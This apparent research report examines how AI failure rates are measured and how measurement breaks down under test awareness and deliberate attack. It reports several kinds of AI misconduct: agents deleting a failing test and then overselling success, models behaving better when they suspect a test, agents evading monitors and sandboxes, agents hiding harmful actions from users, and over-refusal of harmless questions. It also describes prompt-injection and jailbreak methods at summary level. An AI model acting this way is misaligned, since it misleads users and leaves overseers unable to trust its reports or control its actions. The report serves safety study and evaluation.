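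A safety tester can uncover occasional failures by collecting more answers to each request. This won't uncover a wording that always fails if that wording isn't in the test, and testing a similar wording helps only a little. In most families where a leading model failed at all, it failed on exactly one of the four versions. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 failures in total.

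These questions don't test safety behaviors, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. But the benchmark did detect some over-refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although every question was harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its score on all 16 tries by 4.4 percentage points.

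### Models that suspect a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trial in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

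A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines an estimate only if it changes what the model does, and experiments have found effects of different sizes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic weakened patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often. Its good behavior in the original tests therefore depended partly on its suspicion.

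In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, a task with a tempting shortcut. Each model did the task with and without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

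In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description shifted the rate the other way. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

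The two experiments may be compatible. peralice's opening line mentioned behavior as well as a benchmark, so it revealed some of the test's purpose, which is the kind of information that mattered in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. If they are compatible, a developer can't correct for suspicion by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate, because that rate could be too high or too low depending on what the model infers the tester wants.

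Anthropic has published how often its models' suspicion of being tested affects their choices, but not by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company's report on Mythos 5.2 for this omission. The report links test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. A cautious reader could discard those transcripts. An audit that found no failures in 1,000 transcripts would then count as only 570, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5% per transcript. Even 0.5% could be too low if the discarded transcripts contained the strongest temptations to misbehave.

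A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of failure even when the model reasons that everything is simulated.

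### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI now builds some of its tests from real conversations, which makes them more representative and harder to recognize as tests. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders count the failures in these replacements to forecast failures in real use. After the release, they count failures in real answers the same way, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

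The new model can't easily tell that a simulated conversation is a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, such as lying about the use of tools, in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured. When a behavior's rate changed by at least that factor, forecasts from replayed conversations were right about the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in 7 of 13, about as good as chance.

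But a forecast that took much less work did nearly as well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which introduced the method, also tested the assumption that each failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors and had no overall advantage, although the researchers had predicted one in advance. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed substantially from the previous model. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which the developer can't know beforehand.

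The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real tools. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

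The method misses several kinds of failure:

- Rare ones. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with a billion messages a day could have 5,000 failures a day at that rate. The target derived earlier for seriously dangerous help, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per request, is about 185 times lower still.
- Failures among people whose conversations aren't in the sample. The sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive problems, the forecasts could be too low for exactly those problems.
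- Failures that the new model would build up to over many turns. The older model wrote all the earlier answers in each conversation, so the new model never has to deal with the consequences of its own flattery. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but describes those experiments as preliminary.
- Failures that appear only when people start using a more capable model in new ways.

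Outside evaluators generally can't use the full method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the conversations are private. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect when a developer's published rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Rates measured in real traffic

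OpenAI's 2025 figures on suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT users measure how often people need a safe answer, not how often they get an unsafe one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted coding agents' failures in 8,600 real sessions. A model graded each session for two behaviors and marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences.

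| Severe behavior, share of sessions | Public dataset | Zhang's own organization, Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In one case of overselling, an agent converting a set of software tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set. This is an honesty failure under the earlier definition because the report contradicts the record of what the agent did. The rate of severe overselling was about 18 times higher in the public dataset than at Transluce. The two groups may have used different models on different tasks, but neither rate would have been a good estimate of the other.

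A search of logs can find only the failures in the transcripts it covers. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. The company noticed the omission only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. A wider search automatically narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

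Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs. When it did try, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a developer's monitor misses more failures each year, the reported failure rate could fall even if the model's behavior hasn't improved.

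Failures found in real use can improve the next round of tests. After incidents with a new model on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model's behavior safer in real use.

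## What a failure rate means when people look for failures

Some people choose their requests to make the model fail, and a forecast based on ordinary traffic doesn't account for them. If even one of them succeeds, the forecast can become worthless. A failing request that almost nobody sends barely affects the average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly, or publish it so that people who could never have found it can send it too.

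The service in the earlier refusal target receives 100,000 seriously dangerous requests a day. If its model fails on one in ten million, ordinary traffic produces 3.65 failures a year. Someone might then post a prompt on a forum that gets past the model's refusals 80% of the time. If 1% of the next day's dangerous requests use it, the model gives 800 harmful answers that day, as many as ordinary traffic would produce in 219 years. With no change to the model, its failure rate has risen by a factor of 80,000.

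Finding such a prompt by luck would take about ten million attempts. At ten attempts a second and one cent each, that is 12 days and $100,000, which would deter most people, but only one person has to do it. Skilled attackers also need far fewer attempts because they learn from each refusal. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anvil, a system that Anthropic built from Claude to search for weaknesses in its own safeguards. In one test, Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of 0.2% for Anvil and 0.001% for the experts, and the difference is mostly due to who was looking.

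With prompt injection, one attacker can reach many agents without anyone copying his attack. He hides an instruction in a public web page, and every agent that reads the page receives it. If a million agents read the page and the instruction works on 0.2% of them, he takes control of 2,000.

### How success grows with attempts

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts usually grows more slowly than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. The security company Gray Swan has a prompt-injection benchmark with 28 scenarios, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak private data. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker on this benchmark succeeds 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with the 3.0%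 expected if attempts were independent.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a wider gap for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports one for Opus 4.6 in a test where the agent operates a graphical interface.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
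| Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose attacks on Opus 5 work 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never work in the others. The average success rate for one attempt is then 5.6% divided by 28, or 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, for an average of 2.1%. No number of attempts could raise that average above 1 in 28, or 3.6%, whereas the formula for independent attempts would give a figure approaching 100%. Rounding may also account for some of the gap.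 A one-attempt rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2%, and the formula would then give 2.2% for 15 attempts.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show this clustering. In the graphical-interface test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the successes, about 15, were in one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe the attacker's success rate in any of the scenarios. In a coding test, the overall success rate was almost the same, 0.56%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios.

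*Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses the same effect in jailbreaks that try many variations of a harmful request. When requests have unequal chances of success, their average success rate rises slowly over a wide range of attempts, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones take many more tries. The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

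Opus 5's 2.0% figure reflects how well reused attacks work more than how well an attacker could do by searching for new ones. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks came from an earlier competition, and the benchmark's designers kept the ones that worked on many models. An attacker who draws 15 of them isn't reacting to anything Opus 5 does. One who studied the model's refusals and adjusted could do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first. But real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a scenario they can see in full, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

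### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Auto mode, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions, is the clearest example of a system that had a low measured failure rate and then failed against a new attack. Before making it the default on August 14, 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The same attacks succeeded 42 times (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex.

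Those 72 scenarios could hardly show what auto mode added, because the attacks almost never worked without it. Their designers had optimized them against an older model, Opus 4.7. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers all three models. The same announcement also reports a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which built synthetic attacks to find where the classifier fails. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them.

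The day after the announcement, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package. On August 12, veganmosfet (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, described an attack that got the agent to download and run untrusted code in 6 of 10 trials.

Two weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) published a different attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. When a user asked Claude Code to summarize a web page, a series of steps that each looked harmless led the agent to run the attacker's code. Rehberger tested three variants five times each, and they succeeded 3, 3 and 4 times. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked its command.

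Five runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For a variant that succeeded 3 times out of 5, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%, though even 15% is far from zero. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The success rates are for finished attacks and exclude any attempts made while developing them.

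If the 720 attempts without a success were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario repeated the same attack. If all ten always came out the same way, the test would amount to 72 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

Neither limit applies to Rehberger's attack, because both concern attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios, and he built his to defeat this particular feature. If his attacks had been drawn from a population with a 4% success rate, the chance of 10 or more successes in 15 runs would have been about 1 in 40 billion. Testing ten times as many scenarios without a failure would have lowered the cautious limit to 0.4%, but Rehberger's attack would have worked just as often. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that both figures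 are correct, because a benchmark measures only what someone has put into it.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning that it didn't treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports the rest of the reply, which was that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control over the agent's network access, and that a classifier can't be expected to catch determined attacks assembled from harmless-looking steps. Crosley considers this an honest position but thinks the 0.00% should never have been marketed as a property of the product. That seems right, because a reader would remember the 0.00% even though the original announcement said that auto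 mode "does not eliminate risk".

A narrower defense of the test is that Rehberger's attack isn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. Willison (2026) accepted this point from a reader in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A sound test of prompt injection could therefore miss the attack. This defense doesn't cover veganmosfet's attack, which veganmosfet presents as an indirect prompt injection. And even if Rehberger's attack falls outside the test, it still runs someone else's code on the user's computer.

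Anthropic had warned in its July system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The card also included another zero, from a browser test of 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Counted by scenario, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3%, again only for attacks like the ones tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from that result, but also mentioned OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

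### Attacks that work on other models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which many people searched for failures at once. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept the agent from telling the user. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

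| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable by scenario. The rates also depend on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

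For every model, successes rose roughly in a straight line with attempts. If the participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the line should have flattened. It may have stayed straight partly because they kept reusing what worked. For some models the line got steeper after several thousand attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because participants found an effective strategy and reused it. The researchers also found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

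A published attack doesn't always work the second time. When researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, which is often enough for an attacker who can retry.

Attacks also carried over from one company's models to another's, mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Of the 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on others, which may inflate the transfer rates but wouldn't easily explain why attacks transferred mostly in one direction. An attacker who beats the most robust model therefore gets attacks that work on most of the others as well.

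Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, but real attackers usually don't. Effort was also uneven, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The competition provides evidence that every model had failures people could find and reuse, but weaker evidence of how often an agent will encounter one.

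A jailbreak written for one model can also work on its successor. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model blocked 100% of direct requests. The researchers then used an unaltered jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2. It succeeded 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes of effort.

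Testing only direct requests would have given a perfect score to a model that anyone with the right text could jailbreak. The jailbreak also didn't make the model noticeably less capable, unlike the empty successes that Souly and colleagues had described. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

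### Where average rates still fit

Average refusal rates are still useful, because most people who ask for something harmful aren't dedicated attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask for dangerous help. Of these, 950 ask once and give up if the model refuses, while 50 look for a jailbreak and 40 find one. Raising the refusal rate for direct requests from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of people who get help by asking once from 9.5 to about 1, but the 40 with jailbreaks still succeed. How much this helps depends on who is dangerous. Someone planning a biological attack will probably look for a jailbreak, but someone who wants to hurt a neighbor after an argument may give up after the first refusal.

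Direct requests also still succeed surprisingly often. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a coding agent without its outer safeguards, the model refused 89% of plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help with malware. The other 11% succeeded without a jailbreak, and a test limited to sophisticated attacks could miss them.

Accidental harm involves no attacker. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved each action and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Still, an average is the right kind of measure for a developer worried about accidentally losing a database, and Rehberger's attack doesn't make the comparison less relevant.

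Most failures of honesty and sycophancy also arrive by chance, because a user gains nothing by finding a prompt that makes the model lie to him and has no reason to reuse or share it. Multiplying the number of answers by the failure rate therefore gives a fairly good estimate of how many users will be misled. Anthropic monitored Opus 5, mostly in internal use, and found answers that misrepresented how the model had reached them in under 0.01% of cases. That would be better than four nines if the monitor caught every case, which is doubtful. When Anthropic reviewed the model's training transcripts, it found a surprising number of answers that the model had stated confidently while unsure of them.

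An attacker can target a model's honesty by trying to make it deceive someone else. The competition's participants tried to make agents conceal harmful actions from their users, and the 8,648 successful attempts include thousands in which an agent did so. An average rate of dishonesty in normal conversations wouldn't predict how often agents do this under attack.

### Users who rephrase until the model agrees

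Some people search for failures without meaning any harm. A user who wants to quit her job and put her savings into a weak business may ask the model about the plan, dislike the answer, and ask again with more favorable details or a more hopeful tone. She stops when it endorses the plan, so she has sampled the model's answers and kept the one she wanted.

Suppose that a model endorses a bad plan in 5% of its answers, and that each rephrasing is an independent try. Of a million users with a bad plan, 950,000 ask once, and the other 50,000 ask up to ten times, stopping as soon as the model agrees.

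| Users | Number | Chance of getting an endorsement | Users with an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 950,000 | 5% | 47,500 |
| Ask up to ten times | 50,000 | 40% | about 20,000 |

The failure rate per answer is 5% in both groups, so a developer who counts answers would see nothing unusual. But the 5% of users who persist make up 30% of those who get an endorsement, and they are probably the most attached to their plans.

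Real tries aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be wrong in either direction. A model that is firm about one kind of plan may stay firm through every rewording, as in the scenarios where no prompt injection succeeded. But pressure builds when the user stays in the same conversation, and nearly all the sycophancy failures in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues came after the first reply. In Anthropic's election tests, Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests sent as single messages, but responded appropriately in only 91% of conversations where simulated users escalated step by step. Repeating a request can also be enough. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that when harmful requests were repeated unchanged, an informal manual review found that 42% of the goals eventually succeeded.

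Average rates are still defensible in this case if the tester measures the share of users who get a bad answer before they stop asking, rather than the share of answers that fail. The simulated users should also rephrase about as often as real ones do, so that rephrasing becomes part of the operational profile. This works because ordinary users make only a few attempts and mostly don't share the results. It wouldn't work for a jailbreak, because one person can find it after a thousand attempts and share it with others, who can then use it on their first try.

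An agent can itself try repeatedly to get past a safeguard. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a set of 50 tasks that each require an action a monitor forbids. The agents know about the monitor, and nobody asks them to evade it. In the worst results, agents tried to evade the monitor at least once in three runs on 98% of tasks and succeeded on 88%. A developer who measured how often the monitor misses a single forbidden action would underestimate how often a persistent agent gets one past it.

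## Standards based on attack cost, severity and repair time

When people search for a model's failures, developers can report what a failure rate leaves out: how much effort or money it takes to find an exploit, what the exploit gives an attacker, and how long it keeps working. Other branches of security already use measures like these. Cryptographers, for instance, judge a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computing needed to break it.

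### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the price of jailbreaking commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026). The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 attacks against four commercial models through the developers' own services, so the test included the companies' outer safeguards.

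The harmful requests covered 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant help on at least 54 of the 72 goals in a domain (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight goals per domain, and ran the full set only for attacks that did well on smaller samples.

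| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's.

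The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work, so an attacker would have to pay for several hundred tries. The limit therefore depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had stopped after 100, the limit would have been roughly $1,400 for the same models. Most of the cost is for queries, so a developer could make its model look less secure by cutting its prices. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

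Even when the count of universal jailbreaks is zero, there may also be attacks that work on many goals. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against people, the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and rarely raised false alarms. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the goals to get the 75% score needed to count as universal. An attack that worked on half the goals wouldn't count, although someone planning a particular crime may need only one good answer.

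### Why the Minimal Standard is a floor

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks lets someone reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Some developers already meet this requirement using publicly described methods, so a model that fails is less secure than known engineering could make it. Passing means withstanding a sample of well-known attacks, which Timm and colleagues say explicitly doesn't make a model secure.

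They left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and changes the prompt until it works. These attacks require many queries, and running one for every combination and goal would have cost too much. The omission matters most for the models at the top of the table, because adaptive attacks are most useful against models that resist fixed ones. It hardly affects the verdict on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they failed against fixed attacks, which are easier to resist.

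The two kinds of test gave very different results for an older model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it either, but experts at UK AISI developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them to try. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200.

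### Expert hours

UK AISI has measured the safeguards of several generations of models by the expert time needed to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the newer of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

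The time needed to jailbreak a model depends on the type of harm, so a single figure for the whole model would hide large differences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the institute's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in preventing a few kinds of misuse.

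The most recent results are for GPT-5.6. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search it automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its safety report, *GPT-5.6*. The website Penligent, citing the same report, says UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave gives a more favorable estimate, that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The estimates may differ partly because UK AISI attacked versions that OpenAI was still repairing. UK AISI's testers may also be better at finding jailbreaks than most determined experts.

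Expert hours are easier to interpret than the dollar cost of random search, but they depend on the attacker as well as the model. Better tools can quickly reduce the hours needed. For example, a model that once took experts five hours to break would be a much easier target for Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker. Reports of expert hours should therefore include who did the work, what access they had, and when they did it.

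OpenAI avoids part of this problem for GPT-6 Astra by reporting a curve of automated attackers' success at several budgets, measured in attempts. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if none of the n attacks gets harmful help. Readers can then pick the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about.

### Cost in computing power

Some attack attempts take more computation than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those of any helper model that rewrites the prompts. They plot the share of harmful goals achieved against the operations used, and find how many operations it takes to succeed on half the goals. In their example, one model produces the harmful output on the first attempt and another on the tenth. The attack's success rate within ten attempts is 100% for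 both models, although the second takes ten times as much computation to break.

They applied this to small open models. The next table compares three sizes of the same model under two attacks. The first attack uses the model's internals to optimize a string of characters, and the second inserts the request into ready-made templates.

| Model size (parameters) | Optimized string: trillions of operations to reach 50% | Templates: trillions of operations to reach 50% |
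|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

With the first attack, the largest model costs 20 times as much to break as the smallest, but with the templates it costs less than three times as much. An attacker can choose the cheaper method, so the smaller increase is the one that matters. For the same reason, a developer should report the cost of the cheapest known attack, since a high average across attacks is of little use if one of them costs almost nothing.

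A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training had a slightly higher attack cost for templates, but optimized strings reached 50% success against it, which they never did against the original model. Attack costs for the safer version also varied about fivefold by type of harm, with harassment at the high end and cybercrime at the low end. If severe harms have the lowest attack costs, an average over all harms will make the model look safer than it is.

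These costs are useful for comparing models, but none is high enough to deter an attacker. The optimized-string runs took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to particular defenses, and they counted every success equally, however little the attacker gained.

### Grading what the attacker gains

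An easy jailbreak of a weak model may be less dangerous than a difficult one that makes a strong model write working attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the sum determines its level.

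| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort between knowing the technique and having a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
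| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a report kept confidential | Already public |

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores amounts to multiplying the underlying factors, much as adding nines multiplies failure rates. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick fix.

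If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated level 0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a severe rating. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the rating would be 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

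Counting only the harm a jailbreak adds is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since nobody needs a jailbreak to get what a free scanner provides. But severity scores should be dated, because the baseline includes other companies' models and changes over time. If a careless rival releases a model that gives the same help, the jailbreak's score can fall. This is true of any standard that counts only added harm. It would be a bad rule for biological weapons, but the draft covers only cybersecurity.

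### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic proposed the scale after a dispute about severity took Claude Fable 5, its best public model, off the market. Soon after the model's release in June 2026, Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

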